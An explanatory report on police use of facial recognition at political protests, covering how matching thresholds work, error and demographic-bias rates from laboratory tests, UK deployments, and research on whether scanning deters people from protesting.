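# Police Facial Recognition at Political Protests: Errors, Court Cases and the Safeguards That Have Worked

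## How does police facial recognition identify someone in a crowd?

Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with stored faces and scores how alike they are. Police use it to identify an unknown person or to find a wanted person among passers-by. In several countries, including India, Britain and the United States, they have also used it on people at political demonstrations, either during the event or afterwards from recordings. In England and Wales, police cameras scanned 4.6 million faces live during 2024, and officers searched recorded images 252,798 times, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

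### From a face to a score

When a woman in a march walks past a police camera, the software first has to find her face in the video frame, a step called detection. It then locates a few landmarks on her face and uses them to rotate and crop the image into a standard position.

How well the software identifies people depends largely on the camera. Current systems work best with 64 to 128 pixels between the centres of the eyes, according to OSAC's *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), guidance from a US body of forensic scientists. At 80 pixels, an ordinary two-megapixel camera covers a strip about a metre and a half wide. OSAC therefore advises police to mount cameras at roughly head height or a little above, and to manage the flow of people so that they face the lens. But marchers bunch together, block one another's faces and look at their friends. Grother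 (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk on the tests that the US standards agency NIST runs, used the term "capture envelope" for the range of pose, lighting, blur and resolution within which recognition works. Outside that range, the software may miss a face, or it may give a face only a few dozen pixels across a high similarity score against a stranger's.

Next, a neural network turns the cropped face into a template, a string of numbers that the software uses for comparison. According to *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), a frame of about two million pixel values is reduced to an aligned face of 12,544 pixels and then to 512 numbers. No single number represents a feature such as nose width or eye colour. Developers train the network on large numbers of photographs until it produces similar templates for pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for pictures of different people.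 Templates work only with the algorithm that made them. A force that changes its software must recompute them from the original images, according to the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the national guidance for police in England and Wales, so police must keep the photographs if a database is to remain usable over the years.

The software then compares the woman's template with each stored template and gives each pair a score for how alike they are. The score is not the probability that both templates come from the same person, so an officer should not read a score of 0.6 as a 60 per cent chance that the match is her. Grother illustrates this with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2024 scores the pair at 6803.72 and one from 2025 scores it at 0.4118, and both results are strong matches. An algorithm from 2014 scores it at 0.562,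 which is higher than 0.4118 but is a failed match. Interpreting a score requires knowing how often that particular algorithm gives two strangers a score at least as high. For the two recent algorithms, fewer than one pair of strangers in two million would score as high as the Lennon pair did, compared with about two pairs in a thousand for the older one.

### Where to set the threshold

The system reports a match when the similarity score is above a set threshold. Grother describes this threshold as a policy tool that the system's owner sets, which for police systems means the police. Some British forces set it at 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, for live scanning.

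Any threshold will produce some errors, because the scores for photos of the same person overlap with the scores for photos of different people. Two pictures of the same woman, one in bad light and one ten years old, may score low, while two unrelated women who look alike may score high. If police raise the threshold, the system reports fewer strangers but misses more of the people they are looking for. If they lower it, the reverse happens. Engineers track the two kinds of error separately. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches of people *not* in the database that still return a match. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches of people who *are* in the database that fail to find them. If ten people on a police list walk past a camera and seven set off an alert, the false negative rate is 30%. If one in every thousand of the other passers-by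 also sets off an alert, the false positive rate is 0.1%.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) measured the trade-off between false positives and missed matches on a database of 12 million police mugshots. With no threshold, the best algorithms of the time failed to rank the right person first in about 0.1% of searches. With a threshold that allowed no more than one false positive per thousand searches, the two most accurate algorithms missed between 3% and 5% of the people who were in the database. Algorithms have improved since, but reducing false positives still means missing more people.

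The size of the database also matters, because a single search can involve thousands or millions of comparisons. If *f* is the chance that two strangers score above the threshold and *N* is the number of faces in the database, the false positive identification rate is roughly *N* × *f*, as long as that product is small. With a one-in-a-million chance per comparison and 10,000 stored faces, about one search in a hundred returns a stranger. For the 12 million mugshots, Grother and colleagues calculated that limiting false positives to one search in 400 meant the software could wrongly match only one pair of strangers in about five billion. A threshold that suits a list of 600 wanted people can therefore be far too low for a national database, unless the software adjusts its scores for database size, as some products do.

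### What the officer receives

In live scanning, a score above the threshold sets off an alert. Searches of recorded images usually produce a ranked list of candidates instead. Police control that list through two settings, the number of faces to return and the threshold, as the National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) explained in a test of one such product. In Grother's example, a search with the threshold at zero returns eight faces, with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. With the threshold at 3.0, it returns only the first. When police use the software to generate leads, Grother and colleagues noted, the threshold is effectively zero, because a person is supposed to go through the list.

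If the marcher is not in the database, a search without a threshold still returns a full list, with the stranger who most resembles her at the top.

Human review, in which an officer or examiner checks a reported match before anyone acts on it, is meant to catch that. In British live operations, an officer on the spot compares the camera image with the stored one, with help from the system's operator, and decides whether to approach the person. When police search recorded images, a trained operator checks the results and passes any confirmed match to the investigating officer. The Home Office stresses in its factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) that a match is only one piece of intelligence and that officers need reasonable grounds before they arrest anyone.

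However, the threshold can affect how well human reviewers catch errors. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 volunteers pairs of faces, most of them pairs of strangers whom a commercial algorithm had wrongly matched. The volunteers caught some of the errors, but a smaller share at stricter thresholds, which makes sense because strangers who score above a strict threshold tend to look alike. The volunteers were untrained and judged good passport-style photographs, so the result does not transfer directly to trained police examiners or grainy street footage. It does suggest that a force that raises its threshold cannot count on its reviewers to catch the same share of the remaining false matches.

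### Three ways to search a crowd

Live facial recognition scans the face of everyone who walks through a camera's zone, compares it with a watchlist, and alerts officers at once to a possible match. Police normally draw the watchlist from a larger collection of faces for each deployment. British watchlists can include wanted people, suspects, missing people, and people whom police think pose a risk to themselves or others. McMillan (2026) reports in the newsletter article *All Your Faces Are Belong to Us* that police scanned 56,534 faces across two six-hour operations in the English city of Peterborough, using watchlists of 579 and 577 people. The system raised ten alerts, and almost everyone scanned was someone the police were not looking for.

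British police use signs and social media posts to tell the public about live scanning, though POST notes an exception for critical and time-sensitive threats. A marcher cannot learn from a sign whether she is on the watchlist. If the system does not match her to anyone on the list, it deletes her template at once, and police destroy the watchlist after the operation. However, OSAC warns that the law may require police to keep the video, and software can make a new template from a recording at any time.

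In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs a chosen person, usually with a phone, and immediately checks the photo against images of known people. The person generally knows about the photograph but may have little say in it, because the main purpose, according to POST, is to identify people who cannot or will not give their names. South Wales Police and Gwent Police use it, and the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, has begun a six-month trial. The Met says it will delete the biometric data straight away if there is no match. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch said such a tool could "lift the veil of anonymity", Computer Weekly reported.

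Retrospective facial recognition means searching a face from recorded footage or a photograph against a database afterwards. An officer picks the face from CCTV, phone video, doorbell footage or a social media post, and the software works the same way whether it belongs to a suspect or a bystander. In Britain, police usually compare it with photographs taken on arrest. The Police National Database holds more than 16.5 million facial records, and people can be included after an arrest even if they are never convicted. In 2024 it emerged that forces had also searched the passport database, which covers more than 45 million people, most of whom gave their picture in order to travel. This is an example of function creep, the use of a system for purposes other than the one for which it was approved. The Home Office describes signs and announcements only for live scanning, so someone whose face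 is taken from a video of a march will probably hear of the search only if it leads the police to them.

### After the march

Retrospective search can cover more of a protest than the other two methods. A live camera works for a few hours, on one street, with one watchlist. Recordings of a march come from hundreds of phones as well as from the police, and officers can search them months later if someone has kept them. The Metropolitan Police's *Retrospective facial recognition equality impact assessment* describes the method as particularly valuable in long-running cases where conventional methods have not produced a name. It also describes searching a temporary library of images for other pictures of the same subject. At a march, that would let officers take one face and look for it in the rest of the footage.

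Police lose little by waiting to search for a protester's face. Faces change slowly, and in the 2021 NIST tests the more accurate algorithms made fewer errors with photographs taken 18 years apart than middling ones made with photographs taken four years apart. Waiting can even help, because someone who had no police photograph on the day of the march may have one a year later, after an unrelated arrest. The software also improves, so a later version may match a marcher whom today's version cannot. Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself among those of 12 million other people and searched for it with later pictures. Algorithms from around 2023 found it using a photograph with his head turned 60 degrees, and those from 2026 found it using one with his head turned 90 degrees.

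British police have used the method on a large scale after public disorder. The National Police Chiefs' Council credited it with identifying 127 people suspected of serious disorder in the riots of August 2024, which followed protests over the killings of children in Southport. The Home Office cites these identifications as a success. The figure does not show how many other faces from the same footage officers searched, or whose they were.

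### Why protest is a special case, and what counts as protection

A facial recognition match from a march reveals where someone was and, with fair reliability, what she thinks about the war, law or police force she was marching against. The state whose conduct she is protesting holds the database, sets the match threshold, writes the watchlist and decides what to do with the result. Police Professional's *MPS to deploy facial recognition at protests for first time* noted that civil liberties groups warn of a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful activity such as protest because they expect to be watched or punished. The extent of this effect is an empirical question. The law usually addresses such concerns through a proportionality test, under which an intrusion on a right must be needed for a legitimate aim and no greater than that aim requires. British police must satisfy this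 test each time they use facial recognition.

Rules like these are hard to judge, and the only good evidence about them comes from real cases. A safeguard has worked if it prevented police from using facial recognition on protesters, forced them to delete data, ended a prosecution or gave someone a remedy that a court could enforce. For example, if an Indian court struck down a First Information Report (FIR), the document police use to open a criminal case, because it rested on a face match, the rule behind that decision would have worked. A policy that police rewrite after a complaint or lawsuit is weaker evidence, since they can rewrite it again and the new wording may never be tested in a difficult case. There is no evidence either way about a rule that nobody has yet tried to break or rely on.

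In *Met Police boss explains decision to not use facial recognition*, an article about a far-right rally, Jaffer reported that the Metropolitan Police commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said the force had not yet used live scanning at any London protest. The reason might have been legal, tactical or political. In May 2026 the force announced that it would use live facial recognition cameras as part of a protest operation, and it needed no new law to do so.

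## How often is it wrong, and what do the errors mean at a demonstration?

The Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces with live facial recognition in the year to September 2025, and ten of the alerts were false. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (Metropolitan Police, 2025), a summary of the force's annual report, gives the error rate as 0.0003%. This is the false positive identification rate, the number of false alerts divided by roughly everyone who walked past. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) counts 2,077 alerts over 203 deployments that year, so about 0.5% of the alerts were wrong. An officer deciding whether to stop someone after an alert needs this second figure.

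Neither figure gives the false negative identification rate, which police cannot measure on the street because they do not know whom they missed. Measuring it takes a staged test with volunteers.

A system can wrongly flag very few of the faces it scans and still have a very high share of wrong alerts. British Transport Police have been testing live facial recognition at London railway stations. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reported that by June 2026 they had scanned over 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones. The false alert rate per face was about 0.0003%, the same as the Met's, yet the only alert was wrong. Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that by September the count had passed 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no arrests. Either almost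 nobody on the watchlist passed the cameras or the system missed those who did, and the published counts don't show which.

A much smaller share of the Met's alerts are wrong, partly because it sends its cameras to crime hotspots, where people on its watchlist are more likely to turn up. The share can also change a lot over time. In 2020, 87.5% of the force's alerts were wrong, according to the local news site South East Londoner.

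### The staged test of the live system

The best evidence on misses comes from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. Its *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested NeoFace, the NEC software that the Met and South Wales Police use for live scanning.

The laboratory recruited 405 people, most of them through agencies that supply extras and the rest from the police cadets. In July and August 2022 the volunteers walked repeatedly past police cameras during five real operations in central London and Cardiff, among an estimated 132,000 members of the public. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge after every pass to record who had walked by and when. The laboratory then ran the recorded video against a test watchlist of about 178,000 custody photographs of other people. It left the volunteers' own pictures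 off the list to count false alerts and added them to count misses. Each count covered about 4,000 passes. The laboratory ignored alerts on ordinary passers-by because nobody could tell which were correct.

At the software's default threshold of 0.6, the system recognised the volunteers on 89% of passes. It raised a false alert on 12 passes, or 0.30%. Police watchlists are much shorter than 178,000 faces, so Mansfield scaled the rate down in proportion, to 0.017% for a list of 10,000 (about one person in 6,000) and 0.002% for a list of 1,000. An earlier version of NeoFace, using lists of 2,000 to 4,000 faces, had found only 72% of people and raised a false alert for about one passer-by in 1,000.

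The estimate of 0.017% is based on only 12 false alerts. They came from seven volunteers, all aged 21 to 30, and a slightly different group could have produced a noticeably different rate. Some faces are also repeatedly mismatched. When the laboratory searched still photographs, one volunteer's pictures scored above 0.6 against five different strangers, for reasons the laboratory could not determine. A regular marcher with a face like that would trigger more false alerts than average.

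### A march of 10,000 people

Suppose 10,000 people march past the cameras, five of them are on a watchlist of 10,000 faces, and the system performs as it did in the 2023 test. It would correctly flag about 4.5 of the five (0.89 × 5) and wrongly flag about 1.7 of the others (0.00017 × 9,995), so about 28% of its alerts would be wrong.

In a crowd of about 10,000, a system with a false positive rate of 1% finds four or five people on the list but also flags about 100 strangers, so about 96% of its alerts are wrong. A vendor could still truthfully say that the software correctly ignores 99% of people who are not on the list.

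In general, if *M* people march, *W* of them are on the watchlist, the system finds a share *t* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else, then

share of alerts that are wrong = *f*(*M* − *W*) / [*f*(*M* − *W*) + *tW*].

When *W* is small, as it usually is at a political gathering, even a modest *f* dominates the result.

The same software can produce a rate near 1%. Mansfield measured 1.15% when the laboratory lowered the threshold to 0.56 and kept the list of 178,000 faces. The table below applies his rates to the same march, again with five people on the watchlist. Every row uses the stricter of the two face-detection settings he tried, so the 0.60 row differs slightly from the example above.

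| Threshold | Found, out of 5 | False alerts with 1,000 faces on the list | With 10,000 | With 178,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 4.0 | under 0.1 | under 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 4.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.4 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 4.3 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 25 |
| 0.58 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 48 |
| 0.56 | 4.7 | 0.7 | 6.5 | 115 |

Raising the threshold from 0.56 to 0.64 means police miss, on average, less than one more of the five people they are looking for, and it removes 115 false alerts on the longest list. The zero in the top row is uncertain because, if the true rate of false alerts were one in 1,300, the laboratory would still have had about a 5% chance of seeing none in 4,000 passes. At that rate, a march of 10,000 people would produce seven or eight false alerts.

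The Met has recorded far fewer false alerts on the street than the test would predict. At the test's rate of one per 6,000 people, three million faces should have produced about 500, but the force recorded ten. At the recorded rate, a march of 10,000 would produce a false alert about one time in thirty. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* gives a later yearly total of 12. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports one false alert among 470,000 people during a six-month pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London.

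A stricter threshold probably explains part of the gap. *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the Metropolitan Police's log, lists watchlists of about 16,800 faces and a minimum threshold of 0.64 for deployments in January. But POST gives the threshold for the year with ten false alerts as 0.6, so a stricter threshold can't explain all of it. Another reason may be that the force classifies its own alerts, whereas the laboratory knew who each volunteer was. At a deployment in Hammersmith in January 2026, the force logged eight alerts, seven as confirmed true alerts and one as true but unconfirmed. Nobody has published a comparison that shows how much of the difference comes from the software and how much from how alerts are classified.

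### Whose faces the software confuses

Error rates also vary by age, sex and race. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which collects the US agency's findings on these differences, reports that false matches between different people vary much more across groups than failures to match two photographs of the same person, which depend strongly on image quality. In 2019 the agency compared 189 algorithms and found that, depending on the algorithm, false matches could be 10 to 100 times as common for Black and Asian faces as for white ones, with the highest rates among Black women.

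Accuracy has improved greatly since. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a biometrics company that supplies British police, reported that it ranked first in every type of mugshot search in the agency's newest one-to-many tests, including one against 12 million people. It also reported over 40% fewer errors on visa and border photographs than its 2025 entry made, and a place in the top tier for fairness in false positives. These results cover only one company's latest product, tested on photographs that officials took for identification. Grother lists the use of outdated algorithms as a separate risk, and there is an example from Britain.

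Searches of the Police National Database used version 5.5 of facial recognition software from the German company Cognitec. That version dates from 2020, and Cognitec had since reached version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the government published that December, describes tests of the old version with still photographs of the same volunteers. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a database of about 180,000 faces and 3,914 for people who were not.

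With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. It did much worse with people not in the database, and those errors were spread very unevenly. The table gives the share of their searches that returned a stranger at three thresholds. The last column gives the share of people in the database whom the software found at the strictest threshold. The thresholds are on Cognitec's own scale and do not correspond to those in the live test.

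| Group | Stranger returned at 0.7 | At 0.8 | At 0.9 | Right person found at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0% | 83.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0% | 90.5% |
| Everyone | 32.6% | 2.7% | 0% | 91.9% |

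At a threshold of 0.8, the false match rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. It was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men. People in their twenties had a rate of 5.2%, compared with 0.1% for those over 41, so students at a march would face a higher risk of false matches than an older crowd. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false matches, but the system then missed more people, and it missed Black people most often.

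The real database holds more than 90 times as many faces as the test database. Unless the software adjusts for database size, the same threshold would return strangers far more often in real searches.

Police run a retrospective search to identify someone in footage, so a false match points to the wrong person in the database. A woman whose photo is there only because police once arrested her at a march, and never charged her, could come up as a candidate for an offence at another march she did not attend. Candidates usually share the sex and ethnicity of the person in the footage. The National Physical Laboratory compared several mixes of searched faces and concluded that the choice of whom to search can affect who appears on candidate lists more than the algorithm's own bias does. If officers mostly search footage from one community's demonstrations, the people wrongly listed will mostly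 come from that community, whichever product the police buy.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Some forces had known for longer. They complained that a more accurate version of the system gave them fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to keep using the biased one, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The Home Office plans to use an IDEMIA algorithm for a new national search service. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* noted that, when tested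 on the same volunteers, this algorithm found everyone and returned no false matches for any group across a range of thresholds.

Live systems show a similar pattern when police lower the threshold. In the 2023 test, 33 volunteers had at least one false alert at 0.56, and 22 of them were Black, although Black volunteers made up only 29% of the passes. At 0.6 the differences were not statistically significant. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a test of a rival product on the 2022 video. With 18,000 faces on the list and a threshold of 50 on Corsight's own scale, the system flagged no white volunteers by mistake. Its false alert rate was about one in 1,900 overall but one in 375 for Black women, or about 27 for every 10,000 who walked past. British police guidance suggests a rate below one in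 1,000.

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts were of people from Black ethnic backgrounds. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time. If a third were, it would do so about once in 300 times.

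### How a march differs from a test

Testers use good pictures, partly because they need photographs of similar quality to compare groups fairly. In the 2022 sessions the photographer usually took a second picture if the first was blurred or the volunteer's eyes were shut, and the laboratory left out pictures of people in face masks. It also took the reference photographs within a day or two of the pictures they were compared with, whereas a custody photograph may be years old. The images had about 200 pixels between the eyes, several times what a street camera may capture. Mansfield warned that the software might do worse on poorer images.

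NIST (2021) also removed some images from its mugshot tests, mostly profile views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs on walls behind the subject. This lowered every algorithm's miss rate. Demonstrations have plenty of people seen in profile and plenty of printed faces, often on placards.

The live test was closer to street conditions because the volunteers walked through real crowds on a shopping street. But the laboratory told them not to look down at their phones or bunch into one large group, and all five days were bright and sunny. The system still did worse in denser crowds, finding 91% of volunteers when no more than 70 people a minute were walking towards the camera and 85% when there were more. On the busiest day it found 91% of volunteers taller than 170 cm but only 77% of shorter ones, probably because other people hid them from the camera. Faces would be harder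 to recognise in a packed march than in this test.

Police can try to compensate by relaxing the detection settings to accept faces that are smaller or turned further away. This became necessary during the test in Cardiff, where extreme heat broke the cameras and the replacement recorded faces smaller and at a greater angle. The system recognised significantly fewer people until the laboratory relaxed the settings, which restored the earlier accuracy. In London, relaxing them raised the share of volunteers found from 85% to 89%, but it also let in poorer images that were more likely to match a stranger.

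Crowding and poor images therefore tend to raise the share of alerts that are wrong. If the system found only three of the five listed people at the imagined march (60%) and still produced 1.7 false alerts, 36% of its alerts would be wrong. The 60% is an illustration, as there is no comparable staged test at a real demonstration.

### After an alert, right or wrong

The harm from a false match depends on what police do with it. In London, officers did not stop four of the ten people the system wrongly flagged. They spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, according to the Metropolitan Police, and arrested nobody. Shaun Thompson soon walked away after officers in London stopped him because of a false alert, but men whom Delhi Police flagged with facial recognition software went to jail.

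Even a short stop at a demonstration means that an officer has questioned someone about her identity because she attended. A false alert can also affect someone who stayed at home. The National Physical Laboratory pointed out that when the system mistakes a passer-by for a person on the watchlist, that person may be wrongly logged as present. At a march, his record would then include a political act he never performed. Marchers on the watchlist may welcome a miss, since they stay anonymous.

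Better software would reduce all of these errors, but some critics of the police say it would not answer their main objection. After the 2023 test, Big Brother Watch (2023) called live scanning an identity check on innocent people. Dadge, a doctoral researcher, argued in *Facial recognition policing* that accuracy is only one of many open questions about how police use the technology.

A correct alert can be a problem too. Of the 2,077 alerts in the Met's annual count, 2,067 were correct, and 962 arrests followed. Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. An alert counts as correct if the person is on the watchlist, whatever the reason. Some were listed for good reason, such as sex offenders whose court conditions officers wanted to check. But an alert for a peaceful organiser whom police had listed as a risk would also count as correct.

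Suppose police add 200 regular, law-abiding marchers to the watchlist in the earlier example, remove other names to keep it at 10,000, and all 200 marchers turn up. At the rates from the 2023 test, the system would raise about 182 correct alerts and still fewer than two false ones. The share of wrong alerts would fall from 28% to under 1% because police would be identifying far more people who had done nothing unlawful, and a system that made no mistakes would identify all 200.

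## Does facial recognition keep people away from protests?

If the 200 regular marchers in that example learned that they were on a police watchlist, some might stop marching. Others might stay away because they suspected it. It is hard to establish how many people do this, since a researcher at a demonstration can count only those who came. Activists in many countries have told interviewers that surveillance changed how they organise, and a study of China links police purchases of facial recognition to less unrest. Neither result shows how many people stayed at home because of a camera.

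### What people tell pollsters

Most polls on police facial recognition measure approval. In 2019 the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises City Hall, surveyed a weighted sample of more than 1,000 Londoners about live scanning. Just over 57% found police use acceptable, and about 83% did when police were looking for serious offenders, according to the Mayor of London's *Ethics Panel sets out future framework for facial recognition software* (2019). Half thought the technology would make them feel safer, and more than a third had concerns about privacy. The results City Hall announced do not cover whether respondents would still go to an event where police were using the technology.

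Later British research has also found majority support, often with conditions. In a survey by the ICO, 77% of respondents were comfortable with police searching CCTV or social media footage to identify suspects, and 72% with live scanning to find suspects at large events, which could include football matches as well as marches. Jaffer's *Proper oversight needed for police using facial recognition technology* reports an Opinium poll in which most Londoners supported police use, but two-thirds worried that errors could get people into trouble unfairly and 72% wanted the public to have a say. In the Police Foundation's *Focus groups on policing and technology* (2026), most of the 36 participants across three London groups wanted the police to use more technology, with conditions. Support may be falling. Big Brother Watch's *Londoners increasingly sceptical of facial recognition technology* (2026)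 cites a survey in which scepticism rose by 8% in a year.

In a 2019 online survey by Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 67% of respondents in China accepted facial recognition, compared with 50% in the United States, 48% in Britain and 38% in Germany. These figures come from *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes to AI. People who thought the technology improved security were more likely to accept it.

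Someone may be glad that police use facial recognition to find a murderer and still be put off by having her own face scanned on the way to a rally. Protesters are also a small and unusual part of the public. If ten in every hundred adults would consider joining a march against the police, all ten could be among the 28 who did not tell the ICO that they were comfortable with live scanning at large events.

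Pollsters can ask people whether they would avoid a protest where police use facial recognition, but their answers are only predictions. Some people will change their minds, either going because a friend asks them or having second thoughts on the morning of the march.

*'I started seeing shadows everywhere'* (Stevens, Fussey and colleagues, 2023), a study of surveillance in Zimbabwe, reviews several experiments in which researchers reminded some participants of government surveillance and then questioned or observed them. Those reminded were less likely to take part in politics online, and less likely to comment when they believed most people disagreed with them. Other researchers compared Google searches and Wikipedia page views before and after Edward Snowden revealed American mass surveillance in 2013, and found that people looked up sensitive subjects less afterwards.

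All of this concerns reading and writing on the internet. Marching takes more effort, people usually do it with friends, and the possible consequences are different. A direct test would involve announcing scanning at randomly chosen marches and comparing turnout with that at other marches. Police are unlikely to agree to that, organisers would have good reason to object, and marches differ so much in cause and size that a handful would prove little. It would be easier to show volunteers invitations to a march, half of them with a notice about scanning, and ask who would go, though that would again measure intention rather than attendance.

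### Interviews with people under surveillance

*The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 44 opposition politicians, human rights defenders, civil society leaders and journalists, 32 in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe. All had been under government surveillance or strongly suspected it. The great majority said they censored themselves. They also said they were reluctant to deal with anyone they believed the state was watching, and that a loss of trust made it harder for groups to organise. People in Uganda and Zimbabwe gave very similar accounts despite the countries' political differences.

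The interviews suggest that surveillance can weaken a protest well before it takes place. An organiser whose colleagues no longer return her calls may never announce a march, so this effect would not show up in attendance figures.

One objection is that people who oppose a government have a motive to say that it frightens them. Murray and colleagues quote the American legal scholar Daniel Solove, who warned that if courts took such statements at face value, anyone could establish a chilling effect by claiming one. They answer that a pattern across dozens of separate accounts is better evidence than one person's claim. That is fair up to a point, but all of the interviewees came from the same broad political position.

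The choice of interviewees can also bias the result the other way. *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (2026) draws on interviews with 13 people involved in protests against the East African Crude Oil Pipeline in Uganda. Eleven were frontline protesters who had attended at least one protest and been arrested or detained for it. That group could not include anyone who had stayed away from every protest out of fear, so such interviews probably miss the people most affected by surveillance.

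A more basic limit is that Murray and colleagues studied surveillance in general. Their interviewees lived with informers, physical surveillance and phone monitoring as well as digital tools, and the researchers argue that nobody can sensibly separate the effect of one technique from the rest. That may be true for activists in Kampala or Harare, but a judge or police chief deciding whether to allow facial recognition at a march needs to know what would change if only the software were switched off, and the interviews can't show that.

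The largest study of this type has the same limit. Gina Romero, the UN special rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association, worked with Fussey and Murray to collect testimony from 152 activists, human rights defenders and journalists who had been targets of digital surveillance. They were in 84 states, an average of fewer than two per state. Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds* reports that some avoided certain assemblies, while others carried on but used encrypted messages, softened their language or kept a lower profile. The researchers found these effects under both democratic and authoritarian governments, and even where people only imagined they were being watched.

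Older work from democracies supports the idea that people adapt more often than they quit. Stevens and colleagues describe a study of more than 70 American organisations in which activists reported that surveillance deterred new members and made it harder to find money and meeting rooms. They also cite Stephens Griffin, who interviewed British activists spied on by undercover police. He preferred the word "derailing" to "chilling" because the activists lost time and opportunities but did not give up altogether.

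### Chinese police purchases and the weather

The best statistical evidence comes from *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). They used a global database of news reports to count 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, which they sorted into protests, demands and threats. They then searched almost three million government procurement contracts and found about 28,000 that police and other security agencies had signed with facial recognition companies.

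Local police bought more of the technology after unrest. A simple comparison of places with and without facial recognition would therefore mislead, because the places with the most software would also tend to have the most protests. The researchers got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people take to the streets and which the police cannot control. From 18 weather measurements, combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day, they predicted how much unrest each prefecture (an administrative area below the province) should have in each quarter. They then checked whether weather that favoured unrest led to less of it in prefectures whose police had already bought more facial recognition:

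unrest = *a* × (earlier purchases) + *b* × (favourable weather) + *c* × (favourable weather × earlier purchases) + controls.

The controls include fixed differences between prefectures and between quarters. If the technology suppresses unrest, *c* should be negative. In the basic version, *b* was 0.92 and *c* was −0.23, so favourable weather produced about a quarter less unrest where earlier purchases were one standard deviation above average than where they were average.

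Beraja and colleagues found that purchases of the same companies' products by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no significant difference, so the result does not simply reflect well-run local governments buying new technology. Past unrest did not explain it either. High-resolution cameras alone had no effect, but cameras and facial recognition together had a larger effect than the software alone. This fits the idea that filming a crowd is not enough unless the police can identify the people in it.

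The estimate is imprecise. In two of the four versions, *c* is significant only at the 10% level, and in the basic version the 95% margin of error runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The researchers counted events rather than participants, so a rally of 50 people has the same weight as one of 50,000. They defend their counts by arguing that Chinese censors mostly leave reports of local unrest alone, and that the counts closely match those from other sources such as Radio Free Asia.

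The main problem with measuring deterrence is that unrest can fall for other reasons. The researchers say police appear to use the software to identify new faces at a protest, track people they consider suspicious and deter people from joining in. If police detained an organiser and her protest never took place, the data would look the same as if everyone had been too frightened to attend. The result also comes from a state that can punish protesters far more freely than British or American police can, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

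Even so, it is the only one of these studies that links facial recognition specifically to people's behavior in the streets. It also weakens the argument from opinion polls, because China had the highest acceptance of facial recognition among the four countries surveyed in 2019.

### Large crowds under announced scanning

People who doubt that scanning deters anyone can point to big events that went ahead despite it. A large Pride march took place in Budapest in 2025 after Hungary passed a law allowing police to use facial recognition against the marchers. The Metropolitan Police has announced live scanning around the Notting Hill Carnival, a London street festival that draws up to two million people a year. The Guardian's *Facial recognition cameras too racially biased to use at Notting Hill carnival* reported that campaigners had written to the force to object that the cameras unfairly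 targeted the community the carnival celebrates. The carnival is not a protest, and attending it reveals little about a person's politics.

Such crowds are good evidence that announced scanning doesn't empty the streets, but much weaker evidence that it keeps nobody away. If 100,000 people attend a march that would have drawn 110,000 without the cameras, estimates of crowd size are seldom accurate enough to reveal the difference, and there is no camera-free version of the same march to compare it with.

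Scanning can also bring people out. If a threat to identify marchers frightens off 10,000 people and angers another 10,000 into coming, the total stays the same but the crowd changes. The missing marchers would probably include more people who would be at risk if identified, such as immigrants without secure legal status, and the newcomers more people who risk little. Turnout alone therefore can't show whether the cameras deterred anyone. Rain or a dull cause may explain a small crowd at a march with cameras just as well.

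### Proof of deterrence in court

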